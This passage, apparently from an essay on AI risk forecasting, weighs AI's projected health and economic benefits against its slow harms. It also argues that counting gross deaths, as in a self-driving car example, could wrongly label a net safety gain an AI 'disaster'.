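AI's benefits could be much larger than its slow harms. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. The difference, about 1.1 million lives in one year, is nearly 50 times the yearly toll needed to reach a million deaths by 2070. Many respondents doubted that new treatments from AI would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems cause so many of these deaths. Others thought AI could help by reducing poverty.

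The economic gains could also exceed the cost of a bust. Georgieva thinks AI could add about half a percentage point to global growth each year for a decade. At today's level of output, the extra production would total about $36 trillion. If AI added only 0.1 points a year, the low end of the IMF's January range, the total would be about $7 trillion. Both totals far exceed the loss in the IMF's scenario for 2028, but the people who gained might not be those who lost their jobs or savings.

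The 2070 question most naturally counts gross harm, because its wording includes no instruction to subtract benefits. This makes little difference for a pandemic or a cyberattack, which people would still consider a disaster even if AI had also cured malaria.

How deaths are counted can reverse the answer for dispersed harm. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year. If self-driving cars replaced all human drivers and were ten times safer, they would still kill about 120,000 people a year and pass a million deaths in less than nine years. Over the same period they would save more than nine million lives. A gross count with no time limit would therefore classify a large improvement in public safety as an AI disaster. The main reason not to read the 2070 question that way is that it uses the word "disaster".
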